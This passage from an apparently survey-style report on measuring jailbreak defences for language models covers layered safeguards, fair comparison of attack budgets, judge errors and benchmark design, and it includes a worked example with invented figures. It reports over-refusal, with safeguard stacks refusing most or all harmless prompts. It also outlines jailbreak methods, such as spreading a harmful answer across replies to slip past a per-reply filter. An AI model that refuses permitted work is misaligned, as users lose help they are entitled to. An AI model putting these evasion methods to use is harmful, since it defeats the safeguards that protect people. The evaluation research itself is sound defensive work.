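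Interactions between safeguards are much clearer in the false refusals, where no search is involved. Tested separately, the seven safeguards refused 60 of 100 harmless prompts between them. The assembled stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused by itself. Some layers change the prompt or the model's instructions, and together these changes can trigger refusals that neither causes alone. On 400 harmless prompts from another benchmark, the stack refused 398. Adversarial training also causes false refusals, but even the most cautious models in *MIXAT*'s tests answered about a third of the harmless prompts.

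On Llama 2, the full stack blocked all 300 attempts by the genetic search, but it also refused all 500 harmless prompts. With no defences added, Llama 2 had already refused half of the first 100 harmless prompts. Without the guard, the stack let through 6.3% of the attempts, slightly more than the 5.3% let through by its best single defence.

### Choosing the layers

Alotaibi and Ahmed picked their stack to study correlation, and several of its members did little. A developer would choose layers that work well together. Luo and Han propose a procedure for this, called CASCADE, and applied it to 19 attacks and 15 defences:

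1. Group similar attacks, give each attack in a group the same number of queries, and run them on undefended models. Keep the most effective ones, which in their case came to five.
2. Sort the defences by where they act: filters on the user's message, changes to that message, and filters on the reply. Drop those that most reduce the quality of ordinary answers.
3. Test the remaining defences, singly and in combination, against the five attacks.
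4. Combine the best options from different stages and test again.

The stack recommended where security matters most has two filters on the message, a reminder to behave responsibly, and three filters on the reply. It cut attack success by an average of 97.4% across the five attacks and two older models, Vicuna and GPT-3.5. Used alone, the message filters cut it by 82.3%, the reply filters by 86.7% and the reminder by 18.1%. A few other combinations did slightly better but reduced the quality of ordinary answers by about 15%, compared with 9% for the recommended stack.

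Results for two attacks on Vicuna show what each layer contributed. SequentialBreak hides the request in a longer structured text, and ReNeLLM uses a language model to reword the request and place it in an innocent-looking task.

| Defence on Vicuna (Luo and Han) | ASR, SequentialBreak | ASR, ReNeLLM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91% |
| Reminder | 96% | 92% |
| Message filters | 19% | 48% |
| Reply filters | 53% | 4% |
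| Message and reply filters | 19% | 1% |
| Message filters, reminder and reply filters | 5% | 5% |

Against ReNeLLM, the two sets of filters behave roughly as if they were independent, since 48% of 4% is about 2%. Against SequentialBreak, independence would predict 10%, but the reply filters did not reduce the 19% that the message filters allowed. This is only a rough check, because each behaviour got many attempts and the successful prompts may have differed. Whether the same filters complement each other or overlap can therefore depend on the attack.

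The reminder is nearly useless alone, but adding it to the filters cut SequentialBreak's success rate from 19% to 5%. It also seems to have raised ReNeLLM's slightly, from 1% to 5%. The pattern was the same on GPT-3.5, where SequentialBreak's rate fell from 15% to 6% and ReNeLLM's rose from 1% to 7%. As in Yang's tests, a layer's score in isolation is a poor predictor of how it will perform in a stack.

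An average reduction also doesn't give the union rate, which is the share of behaviours that at least one of the five attacks breaks. For the full stack, the usual limits put that share between 5% and 11% on Vicuna and between 7% and 14% on GPT-3.5.

Luo and Han then tested the stack on two newer models with 200 HarmBench behaviours. None of the five attacks succeeded against GPT-5.4 mini. On Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, four failed completely and SequentialBreak succeeded on 16.5% of behaviours, so the union rate is also 16.5%. This weakness is easy to miss in the average reduction of 96.3%.

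The stack refused about 8% of harmless XSTest prompts on the newer models, up from none but far below Alotaibi and Ahmed's 83%. But the filters need a lot of computing power. They contain 43 billion parameters in total, about six times as many as Vicuna, and the stack added about two seconds to the average reply from a Llama 3 model.

Luo and Han chose the attacks for their success against undefended models, without tailoring them to the stack, and acknowledge that this may miss attacks aimed at particular defences. Four of the five attacks use templates or suffixes fixed in advance. One of these is called "Adaptive" because it comes from Andriushchenko and colleagues' work on adaptive attacks, but here it is static, using the same template and suffix for every model.

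### Attackers who aim at the stack

Nasr and colleagues broke several filters one at a time by searching for attacks while the filter was running, so a stack of such filters needs to be tested against an attacker who targets all of them. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) report in *STACK* that an attack designed for a whole defence pipeline succeeded on 71% of requests, while a strong standard attack succeeded on none.

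Many people who misuse a model will never design such an attack, and layers are good at stopping simpler ones. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests on Vicuna, one ready-made suffix, added unchanged to every request, succeeded 32% of the time without a defence and never with the perplexity filter. That filter was almost useless against the genetic search. A layer that takes little compute can be worth keeping for the attacks it stops, provided it refuses few harmless prompts. FAR.AI, the organisation behind the AI Security Leaderboard, has proposed a minimum standard for safeguards that, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), consists entirely of defences developers already use in their products.

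Layers don't have to multiply refusals either. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack, any blocking layer could veto a request, so a false alarm from one layer was enough to block it. Cunningham and colleagues instead arranged Anthropic's filters so that a probe that needs little compute scores every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a classifier. The system then decides based on a weighted average of the two scores. During a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe passed on about 5.5% of conversations, but the system would have refused only 0.05%. The drawback is that the classifier never checks conversations the probe doesn't flag, so the probe's threshold for flagging has to be low.

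People then attacked this system about 198,000 times over an estimated 1,736 hours, looking for a single method that would get detailed answers to eight dangerous questions. One attack got past the filters on more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give, but no attack did so on all eight.

These attackers could see what failed and change their approach, so this test is better evidence for layered defences than any test with static attacks. It is less clear how much the new design improved on Anthropic's older filters, which allowed 13 such attacks in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about four, and there would be one or none by chance about 12% of the time. The test also covered a narrow set of subjects. Experts working outside the paid testing programme found universal jailbreaks for an earlier two-stage version,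 though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

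## When is a comparison between one attack and many fair?

A union of six attacks makes at least six attempts at each behaviour, while a single attack may make only one. The judge also has six chances to mistake a failed attack for a success. The union could therefore have a higher success rate than the single attack even if all six attacks exploited the same weakness, and part of a measured gap may come from extra attempts or judging errors.

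### Six attacks or six tries?

If each of K independent tries at a behaviour has the same chance of success p, the formula for the union of independent attacks simplifies to

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

If each try succeeds independently with probability p = 20%, the chance that at least one of K = 6 tries succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74%. This is the same whether the tries come from six attacks or from one attack run six times. A union rate of 74% for six attacks with ASRs of 20% therefore doesn't show that the attacks complement one another. To show that, a tester has to run the best attack six times and find that the six different attacks have a higher union rate.

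The formula applies to a single behaviour, but an attack's chance of success can vary between behaviours. An attack with an ASR of 20% might have a one-in-five chance on every behaviour, in which case six runs would break about 74% of them. Or it might always work on a fifth of the behaviours and never on the rest, in which case six runs would still break only 20%. Most attacks fall somewhere in between, so putting an average ASR into the formula gives an upper bound on the share of behaviours that repeated runs would break.

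Actual success rates can be far below the ceiling. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, random rewording broke 17.3% of behaviours on a CAT-trained Llama 2 model within 1,200 attempts. With six times as many attempts, the ceiling is 1 − 0.827⁶ = 68%, but the measured rate was 22.0%. Most of the behaviours that survived the first 1,200 attempts were nearly immune to this attack. If a different attack broke them, more attempts at random rewording could not have achieved the same result.

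### Do the published unions include this control?

Neither of the main union studies gives the single attack as many tries as the combined attacks. Maple and colleagues ran one search with each of PAIR's three sets of instructions, but they never ran three searches with the best set.

Their figures give a range for what three searches with the best set could have achieved, shown in the last column of the table. The lower figure applies if every search breaks the same behaviours, and the upper figure is the ceiling from the formula.

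| Model and rounds of refinement | Best set, one search | Union of three sets | Best set, three searches (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, one round | 24% | 48% | 24% to 56% |
| Mistral 7B, three rounds | 69% | 88% | 69% to 97% |
| Qwen3 0.6B, one round | 35% | 66% | 35% to 73% |
| Qwen3 0.6B, three rounds | 75% | 93% | 75% to 98% |

All four unions fall inside the range. The different instructions may have reached different behaviours, or three searches with the best set might have done just as well.

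*MIXAT* also lacks the control, but its repeated runs allow a rough check. Against the CAT-trained Zephyr model, TAP broke 42.5%, 27.5% and 47.5% of behaviours in three runs. If the runs were independent, TAP would have broken about 78% of behaviours at least once, while all the attacks combined never broke more than 70% in a single run. Three runs of TAP could therefore have matched or beaten one run of all the attacks, depending on how much TAP's successes overlapped, which we can't tell from the published figures.

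How much this matters depends on the conclusion. Most of the gap between GCG and the union on R2D2 came from switching to PAP, and there is no reason to think more runs of GCG would have closed it. Only the last five behaviours came from adding further attacks, and a second run of PAP might have added as many. Comparisons between defences are also safer, because *MIXAT* used the same attacks on each one.

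### Matching the budgets

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions for comparing success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare, and the tests must measure those quantities accurately.

One of their examples fails the first condition. Generation Exploitation attacks a model by varying the settings that control how it picks its next word, without changing the prompt. Its developers reported an ASR of 89% on a Llama 2 model, compared with 31% for GCG. But they collected 392 answers per request for their own attack and only one for GCG. If each answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 will be. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one.

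They then reran the experiment on two Llama 2 models, with 49 answers per request at each of 49 settings. The success rate for a single answer stayed at about 20% except at the most random settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 answers rose as the settings became more random. Randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests but gave others a small chance where they had had almost none. With 49 tries, many of those small chances led to at least one success.

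A simple control is to repeat the plain request as many times as the attack is tried. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each, with the model's output set to be very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer was judged harmful. Chu and colleagues had earlier used the same requests to compare 17 jailbreak methods. The best method reached 88% with about 50 tries, while sending each plain request once reached 31%. The two teams used different judges, so the five-point difference between 83% and 88% means little. Some of the requests were also barely harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps.

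In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (October 2026), Nguyen and colleagues got a similar result without an unusual setting. They tested eight attacks on three open models with 50 requests from AdvBench. When they sent each request to Llama 2 7B once, with no attack, it never gave a harmful answer. When they sent each request 100 times at a common default setting, still with no attack, their most detailed judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. By the same judge, none of the eight attacks succeeded on more than 30% of requests with this model, although each attack produced at most 25 answers per request.

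Changing the budget can also change which attack looks better. Nguyen and colleagues compared DeepInception, which wraps the request in layers of science fiction, with an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request. On Vicuna, DeepInception succeeded on 32% of requests with one answer per request, and rewriting succeeded on 64% with five searches of up to five rounds each. When they allowed both attacks five answers per request, DeepInception rose to 66% and rewriting fell to 16%. This change also cut rewriting from five starting points to one, so the number of answers may not be the only cause of the reversal.

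He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, tested 11 attacks on five models under a stricter rule. Every answer from the target counts towards the budget, including refusals and answers from an attack's warm-up phase, and the count stops at the first success. On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP had a higher success rate than random rewording after five calls (60.5% against 43.5%), but random rewording was ahead after 100 calls (96.0% against 91.5%).

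Extra tries can't explain every difference between attacks. On GPT-OSS-120B, eight fixed templates that disguise the request as code succeeded on 83.5% of behaviours, with at most eight calls each. TAP succeeded on 22.5% with up to 100 calls each. The contrast is clearer in *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), which gave two attacks the same 100 queries against the same defended Llama model. The full budget added 62.3 percentage points over a single query for an attack that works through code, and 3.0 points for one that alters characters.

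A tester who matches budgets has to decide what to count. He et al. count calls to the target because every black-box attack needs them and anyone can observe them, whereas outsiders can only estimate the computation inside a closed model. This choice favours attacks that do much of their computation outside the target. ReNeLLM reached an average success rate of 98.7% with only 3.9 calls to the target per behaviour, but a second model may rewrite the request several times before each call, and the count leaves out those rewrites. *Jailbreak Foundry* doesn't match budgets. It runs each attack as its developers did, to reproduce their results, and reports the tokens used alongside the success rate.

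A matched test of one attack against many could give 60 calls to the best attack and ten calls to each of six attacks. Attacks improve at different speeds as they get more calls, so the winner at 60 calls may not be the winner at 600.

### How judging errors add up

A union of attacks counts a request as broken if any attack succeeds, so the judge's false alarms accumulate. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies and its errors are independent, six attacks that all fail completely will appear to have a combined success rate of 1 − 0.98⁶ = 11%, and 36 failed configurations of one attack will appear to have a rate of 52%.

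Some judges make more mistakes than that. *ATTCK-R* (2026) compared a language-model judge with human labels on 279 replies. The judge flagged 15 of the 157 harmless replies, or 9.6%, and missed 18 of the 122 harmful ones. At that false-alarm rate, six failed attacks would appear to break 45% of behaviours. Misses matter less in a union, because the judge has several chances to flag a behaviour that several attacks break. Testing more attacks therefore tends to inflate the count of broken behaviours.

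Assuming that the judge's errors are independent is pessimistic, though. A judge that misclassifies replies on a certain topic will probably do so every time, so its errors will fall mostly on the same few behaviours. A blunt refusal is also harder to misclassify than a long, evasive answer.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used human labels to check 6,642 replies that an automated judge had flagged as harmful, from five attacks on four models. People agreed that 1,437 of them (22%) were harmful. (The paper's text gives 78%, apparently because it swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless.) Best-of-N, the random-rewording attack, benefited disproportionately from false alarms. The paper also reports that other judges did little better than chance on such replies, but this was a hard test because it included only replies that one judge had already flagged as harmful.

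*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), however, found that false alarms often affected runs with repeated sampling less than single tries. Two people checked 400 replies that had been flagged as harmful. Most of the successful runs had produced several harmful replies, so one mistake didn't change the verdict on the behaviour.

The two findings are compatible. An attack that works well usually produces several flagged replies for each behaviour, and at least one is likely to be really harmful. When an attack rarely works, a behaviour may count as broken because of one flagged reply in thousands, which the judge may well have flagged by mistake. *A Coin Flip for Safety* therefore recommends collecting several flagged replies for each behaviour. It also corrects the ASR by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that are really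 harmful.

Judges can also disagree because they define success differently. Nguyen and colleagues used three judges: a search for refusal phrases, a classifier trained on human preferences, and a language model that follows the StrongREJECT rubric, which scores how specific and convincing an answer is. The first three rows of the table average over the three models they tested, and the last two cover only Llama 2.

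| Test | Refusal phrases | Trained classifier | StrongREJECT rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Languages with little text online | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| PAP (persuasion) | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Plain request, asked once | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Plain request, asked 100 times | 100% | 80% | 50% |

The language attack ranks first of the eight under the first two judges and last under the third. On Vicuna, 31 of the 50 final replies only translated the request back into English, so they contained no refusal but gave no help. Neither of the two more sophisticated judges is consistently stricter, since the classifier counted no successes for DeepInception and the rubric counted 56 out of 150.

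Any set of attacks that includes the language attack would have a combined success rate of at least 96% by the first judge. The choice of judge also changes the apparent success rate of repeated plain requests. Nguyen and colleagues looked through the replies themselves and put the true rate at roughly 42% by an informal standard, close to the rubric's 50%.

Using the same judge throughout doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. If a judge catches a share TPR of the harmful replies and wrongly flags a share FPR of the harmless ones, then on average

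measured ASR = TPR × true ASR + FPR × (1 − true ASR)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two models that both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rate is 60% for one model, where the judge's errors are mostly false alarms, and 46% for the other, where they are mostly misses. Judge errors can create the same kind of false difference between two attacks, or between a model and its defended version.

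Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, ran two popular judges on more than five million replies. The attack success rates measured with the two judges differed by up to about 25 percentage points, depending on the attack and the model.

### How much can 40 behaviours show?

Even with matched budgets and a perfect judge, a small test leaves a lot of uncertainty about an attack's success rate. If an attack would succeed on a share q of all the behaviours the test could have included, the probability that it fails on all 40 behaviours in a random sample is (1 − q)⁴⁰, which falls to 5% when q is about 7%. An attack with no successes on 40 behaviours could therefore, at 95% confidence, have a true success rate of up to about 7%.

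*MIXAT* reports a similar case. With the attacks that need less computation, the union rate against the MixAT-trained Zephyr was 0% on the usual 40 behaviours and 6.7% on 240. The two results are consistent, but a developer who took 0% to mean that these attacks never succeed would have been wrong about 16 of the 240 behaviours.

The uncertainty is larger when the success rate is near 50%. Beyer and colleagues calculate that 75 successes on 150 prompts give a 95% interval from 42% to 58%. They also point out that real requests won't resemble the benchmark's, so the true uncertainty is greater.

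When the whole test is repeated, the result can shift by more than such formulas predict. For example, PAIR's successes against the CAT-trained Zephyr fell from 17 behaviours to two. If PAIR had a fixed chance of success on each behaviour and nothing else changed, the standard deviation between runs would be at most about 2.6 behaviours. Something else must have varied that affected many behaviours at once, perhaps the attacking model's choice of approach.

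Small choices in the software also affect the ASR. When Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against Llama 3.1 8B with several reasonable versions of the prompt format, the number format and the filter for unusable tokens, the ASR ranged from 71% to 85%. Leaving out the system message lowered it to 47%. A tester who compares the single-attack figure from one paper with the union from another may be measuring these differences in software.

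Beyer and colleagues acknowledge that small tests are quicker, cost less and can still reveal a large effect. GCG elicited no harmful behaviours from R2D2, while the union of attacks elicited 31, a difference far larger than sampling error.

### Attackers don't have to match budgets

A real attacker can retry an attack, switch to another and stop at the first success. If a developer wants to know how many requests such a person could get answered, the union of successes across many attacks is the right kind of measure, even when it includes more tries than a single attack gets, provided the successes are real.

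The same figure is poor evidence that the attacks complement one another. Researchers need the resampling control to support a claim that different attacks exploit different weaknesses. Testers with limited computing time also need it when deciding whether to add a sixth attack or rerun the best of the first five.

How many tries an attacker gets depends on the system. Companies that host models limit the rate of requests and may suspend accounts, so He and colleagues consider unlimited access unrealistic. *A Coin Flip for Safety* excludes hosted models partly because submitting harmful requests often got accounts suspended. Beyer and colleagues add that a provider could filter thousands of near-identical prompts because they form a pattern, whereas an attack that works out one good prompt in advance is harder to spot. Someone who has downloaded a model's parameters faces none of these obstacles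 and can keep trying for as long as their computing budget lasts.

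## What should an evaluation run and report?

Anyone testing a defence has to choose behaviours, attacks, budgets and a judge, and researchers have rarely made the same choices. Mazeika and colleagues surveyed the field before building HarmBench and found at least nine different set-ups, and the papers seldom compared the same attacks. Several groups have since proposed rules for parts of a test. No single proposal is enough, but they mostly cover different parts, so a tester can combine them.

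### Two shared benchmarks

HarmBench and JailbreakBench each fix the harmful requests, the judge and the way the model generates its replies.

| | HarmBench | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful behaviours | 510 | 100 |
| Matching harmless requests | None | 100 |
| Reply length | 512 tokens | 150 tokens by default |
| Main judge | Llama 2 13B, trained for the task | Llama 3 70B, given written instructions |
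| Attacks | 18, run under the same conditions | Any that researchers submit |
| Rule against tuning | No tuning on the 410 test behaviours | No use of the benchmark's judge |

Mazeika and colleagues found that the limit on reply length could change the attack success rate by up to 30% when the judge searched for refusal phrases. If an attack makes the model work through a puzzle before answering, the answer might fit within 512 tokens but not within 150.

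The two rules against tuning prevent different problems. HarmBench sets aside 100 behaviours for development, because a developer who trained on the test behaviours could teach a model to refuse those particular requests and little else. JailbreakBench's rule stops developers from tuning attacks and filters to the quirks of its judge.

The choice of requests is also important, because a test that uses only AdvBench may miss the requests where a model's help would matter most. One member of the HarmBench team used a search engine to try 20 requests from AdvBench and 20 of HarmBench's "contextual" behaviours, and could answer half of the first set but none of the second. Contextual behaviours come with specific material, such as a profile of the person the user wants to deceive. Models also complied with them considerably more often.

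Neither benchmark detects over-refusal well. Mazeika and colleagues tested R2D2 on general conversation, where it scored 6.0 to a comparable model's 6.5, and concluded that the training had preserved general performance. *MIXAT* later found that R2D2 refuses about two-thirds of XSTest's harmless prompts. JailbreakBench includes harmless requests, but Chao and colleagues flag a model or defence only if it refuses more than 90% of them, so Llama 2, which refused more than 60%, would not be flagged.

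Chao and colleagues say that testers should tailor attacks to the defence, so they don't standardise attack code. But for their table of defences, they replayed prompts that had worked on unprotected models, which they describe as possibly the simplest kind of evaluation. Their benchmark, JailbreakBench, also excludes prefill attacks.

HarmBench doesn't cover multi-turn attacks either. Cisco (2026), which sells AI security products, compared the success rates of single-message and multi-turn attacks on the same models. The gap was 55 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro and 35 points in the opposite direction for Nova Lite, so a tester can't use one rate to estimate the other.

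### Current attacks and complete records

A benchmark with a fixed list of attacks soon goes out of date. *Jailbreak Foundry* addresses this with language-model agents that turn a paper about an attack into working code. One agent writes a specification from the paper, a second writes the program, and a third checks the program against the specification line by line. The process takes 28 minutes on average.

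Of the 30 attacks in the collection, 22 had official code, and the agents rebuilt the other eight from the papers alone. The success rates differed from the published ones by 5.7 percentage points on average, ranging from 16 points below to 20 points above. The system makes an extra repair attempt only when an attack falls more than ten points short, so mistakes that make an attack look too strong are more likely to remain, which matters when comparing attacks.

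The program then runs every attack on the same requests with the same judge and saves a record for each request. Anyone can calculate a union rate from those records. However, the attacks keep the settings from their original papers, so their budgets differ, and nobody tailors them to a defence.

Maple and colleagues propose a reporting rule rather than a set of tests. Anyone who evaluates an attack with adjustable settings should list the variants they tried and report the success rate of each, the best and mean rates, the variant sensitivity measure and the union. They argue that this takes little extra work, because a researcher who reports the best variant has usually run the others already. It also doesn't require testing every possible setting.

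Some papers already show how much an attack's settings can affect its success rate. Maple and colleagues cite an attack that hides requests in computer code, which succeeded on 24% of requests against Claude 2 when the code was in Python and on 74% when it was in Go.

Maple and colleagues argue that the best variant's success rate may not fully show what an attacker can do, because an attacker can try several variants, which may succeed on different behaviours. A test that follows their proposal could still be misleading, since the proposal doesn't require an attack designed for the defence, a control for extra attempts or any harmless requests.

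Xu and colleagues would add many more measures. Their framework has seven for attacks, three for defences and four for judges, which cover questions such as whether an attack works consistently when repeated. These are useful, but a plain file of outcomes, with a row for each behaviour and a column for each attack and run, might help readers more. They could use it to calculate the best rate, the mean or the union for any set of attacks, including sets the tester didn't consider.

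### Trying to break the defence

Nasr and colleagues focus on how hard the tester tries. They advise researchers who propose a defence to spend time attacking it by hand, because its designers are often best placed to find its weaknesses. They say these researchers should also release the code and give other people an easy way to send prompts to the defended system. Companies should let human testers attack their systems and tell them how the defences work.

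Nasr and colleagues warn against relying on automated judges, which an attack can fool like any other model. They consider passing an automated test necessary but not sufficient, and they don't want developers to treat beating their attacks as the goal. They think the most an evaluation can show is that a serious attempt to break the defence failed.

Their competition is an example of a serious attempt with human testers. Participants could watch the model's reasoning and actions as it processed their text, then revise the text and try again. A successful attack earned 5,000 points minus the number of tokens used, so participants had a reason to keep improving an attack that already worked.

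Attacks tailored to each defence don't give a fair ranking of defences, as Nasr and colleagues acknowledge about their own results. A fixed set of attacks is better for ranking but worse at finding weaknesses, so a good evaluation should include both kinds of attack. With tailored attacks, it is also hard to tell when a tester has tried hard enough, and researchers who hope to publish a successful defence have a reason to stop early.

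### Official guidance and the MLCommons benchmark

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advises developers to choose independent testers with no conflicting incentives and to reward them for success. It also recommends that the testers know at least as much about the system as an attacker would. These voluntary recommendations appear in a public draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025).

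NIST also advises comparing the testers' skills, time and resources with those of a realistic attacker. If the testers have less, the developer can compensate by making their task easier, for example by giving them more access to the model or splitting a complex task into parts. This partly answers the question of when to stop testing, because it ties the testers' effort to a particular kind of attacker.

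The draft suggests testing the model without safeguards, with safeguards and as part of a finished product. It also recommends that developers record the testers' goal, expertise, resources, access and time, and summarise how far they succeeded. Its section on testing safeguards doesn't recommend reporting results by attack, a union rate or a measure of over-refusal, so a developer could follow it closely and still publish a figure that can't be compared with others.

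The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) has a broader scope and sets out five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, and by whom.
2. Describe the safeguards.
3. Collect evidence that they work.
4. Plan regular reassessment.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient.

The evidence can come from human testers, existing datasets and automated attacks. The AI Security Institute recommends that outside organisations gather or review some of it. The five steps don't specify which attacks to run, so a developer could rely mainly on a static dataset, although an outside reviewer might object.

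In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* (2025), the institute connects test results to decisions about release. Testers estimate how much effort an attacker needs to get past the safeguards, and a model of attackers' behaviour then estimates how much misuse the safeguards would prevent. Because testing everything at once is often impractical, the institute suggests testing components separately and combining the results. But in Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiments, a stack of six safeguards let through more than expected from the separate tests, so at least one test should cover the complete system.

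MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, takes a more standardised approach. It first scores a model's safety on ordinary harmful requests, then scores it again under publicly known jailbreak attacks. MLCommons calls the difference the *Resilience Gap* and reports it overall and for each type of hazard. All 39 models it tested scored lower under attack.

The gap between how often a model answers plain and disguised harmful requests depends on its starting point, so a smaller gap doesn't always mean a safer model. Suppose model A answers 30% of plain harmful requests and 35% of disguised ones, while model B answers 1% and 15%. Model A has the smaller gap, 5 points against 14, but model B is safer in both conditions. In version 0.5, MLCommons withheld the names of the models, so customers couldn't use the results to choose between them.

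Official guidance on benchmarks may not settle these questions soon. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of government AI institutes, excludes safeguard testing, including automated parts such as refusal tests.

### What developers publish

Figures from AI companies are hard to compare. Nasr and colleagues list xAI's model card for Grok 4 and work by the Llama team among the evaluations that reuse fixed sets of known attacks. OpenAI's GPT-Red and the people who tested Anthropic's newer filters could both adapt their attacks, but neither company's headline result is a union rate. OpenAI reports a share of attempts, and Anthropic reports whether any single method worked on all eight questions. Even if none did, different methods could together have worked on all eight.

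Outside testers can at least test different companies' models under the same conditions. FAR.AI did this with four leading models for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* and estimated what it would cost to jailbreak each one reliably.

### A worked example

Suppose a company runs a public chatbot on an open model with eight billion parameters. As a defence, the company has trained the model to refuse persuasive rewordings of harmful requests and added a filter that checks each reply and replaces harmful ones with a refusal. All the results below are invented.

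The tester starts with the threat model, a description of the attacker and what the attacker can do. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Knight, Kritz and colleagues, 2025) argues that tests should reflect what real attackers might do and measure a product against a clear safety specification. Here, the attacker can reach the product only through the chat window but has read a description of the defence. The attacker can send 60 messages per harmful request before the company closes the account, and can download the original open model.

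The main test uses 200 text behaviours from HarmBench's test set. The tester chooses each attack's settings on the development behaviours, then runs six attacks from different families, with ten messages per attack for each test behaviour. For the suffix attack, the tester searches for one suffix per behaviour on the open model, then tries that suffix and nine found for other behaviours. The multi-turn attack uses its ten messages in one conversation.

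The tester runs everything on the chatbot with and without the defence, and saves each prompt, reply and verdict. Two people read the replies that the judge flags, and a behaviour counts as broken only if both confirm that the attack succeeded. They also read a sample of the other replies to estimate how many successes the judge misses. The tester computes the union from the confirmed successes.

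Two controls each use 60 messages per behaviour. One repeats the plain request. The other repeats the multi-turn attack, which was the strongest attack on the development behaviours, in six separate conversations.

The tester then designs an attack for this defence. The filter checks replies one at a time, so the tester tries to spread a harmful answer over several replies that each look harmless. The judge has to read the whole conversation to recognise a success. Finally, the tester sends the 250 harmless XSTest prompts to both versions.

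| Invented results | Messages per behaviour | Broken without the defence | Broken with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffixes from the open model | 10 | 84 of 200 | 2 of 200 |
| Persuasion | 10 | 108 | 16 |
| Rewriting with feedback | 10 | 126 | 24 |
| Encodings | 10 | 58 | 10 |
| Human-written templates | 10 | 116 | 6 |
| Multi-turn conversation | 10 | 134 | 30 |
| **Union of these six** | 60 | 184 | 52 |
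| Plain request, repeated | 60 | 38 | 4 |
| Multi-turn conversation, repeated | 60 | 170 | 44 |
| Attack designed for the defence | 60 | 148 | 96 |
| *Harmless prompts refused* | 1 | 10 of 250 | 35 of 250 |

If the company had run only the suffix attack, it could have advertised an attack success rate of 1%. The rate is 15% for the best of the six attacks, 26% for the union of all six, and 48% for the tailored attack.

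The company can fairly claim that its defence helps against known attacks, since the number of behaviours broken by at least one of them fell from 184 to 52 and every attack became less effective. It should also report that the attacker in its threat model can break about half of the behaviours. The 95% interval for the tailored attack runs from 41% to 55%, and someone else might design a better one.

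Without the defence, the tailored attack broke fewer behaviours than the repeated multi-turn attack (148 against 170), but with the defence it broke more than twice as many (96 against 44) using the same number of messages. Its advantage therefore comes from fitting this defence, so the company should make the filter read whole conversations.

Together, the six attacks broke 52 behaviours, while repeating the best one broke 44. This difference doesn't show that the attacks complement one another. Suppose 18 behaviours were broken only by the set of six and ten only by the repeated attack. If the two approaches were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur by chance nearly one time in five.

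The defence also raised the refusal rate on harmless prompts from 4% to 14%. Whether that is acceptable depends on who uses the chatbot, so the company should publish this figure beside the others. The company also cannot make any claim about an attacker who gets 600 messages, or one who obtains the trained model's parameters.

### What such a test costs

Mazeika and colleagues report that GCG takes about 20 minutes per behaviour on one high-end graphics processor for a model of about this size. At that rate, the 200 suffix searches would take about 67 hours. The attacks and controls would send up to 48,000 messages to each version of the chatbot. Excluding the union row, the table contains 1,214 successes for people to confirm. At two minutes each, each reader would need about 40 hours, plus time to check any false alarms.

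A tester can save money by running the attacks that need the least computation first. Old human-written templates broke RPO on every behaviour in *MIXAT*'s test, and experts don't need to spend a week on a defence that fails so badly. The tailored attack matters most for a defence that withstands the earlier attacks, as circuit breakers did. Human testing costs more; Nasr and colleagues' competition had $20,000 in prizes.

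Query counts can understate the effort an attack takes. JailbreakBench lists an average of two queries per behaviour for one attack on Vicuna, but Chao and colleagues note that this excludes the queries needed to develop the attack's template and starting suffix. A report should therefore give the effort needed to design an attack separately from the effort needed to use it.

Publishing the attacks also has a drawback, because developers can train on them. Chao and colleagues suggest using JailbreakBench's stored prompts as a starting set for adversarial training. This may produce safer models, but the prompts are then no use for testing those models. A low attack success rate on a well-known set could mean that the defence is good or that its developers had already seen the attacks.

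Testers can keep some behaviours and whole attack families private, but then outsiders can't check or repeat the results. A reasonable compromise is to publish the older attacks in full, reserve a smaller set for an independent tester, and replace that set regularly. *Jailbreak Foundry* makes it quicker to add newly published attacks, though developers can read the same papers. Attacks designed after the defence is finished are much harder to train against in advance.
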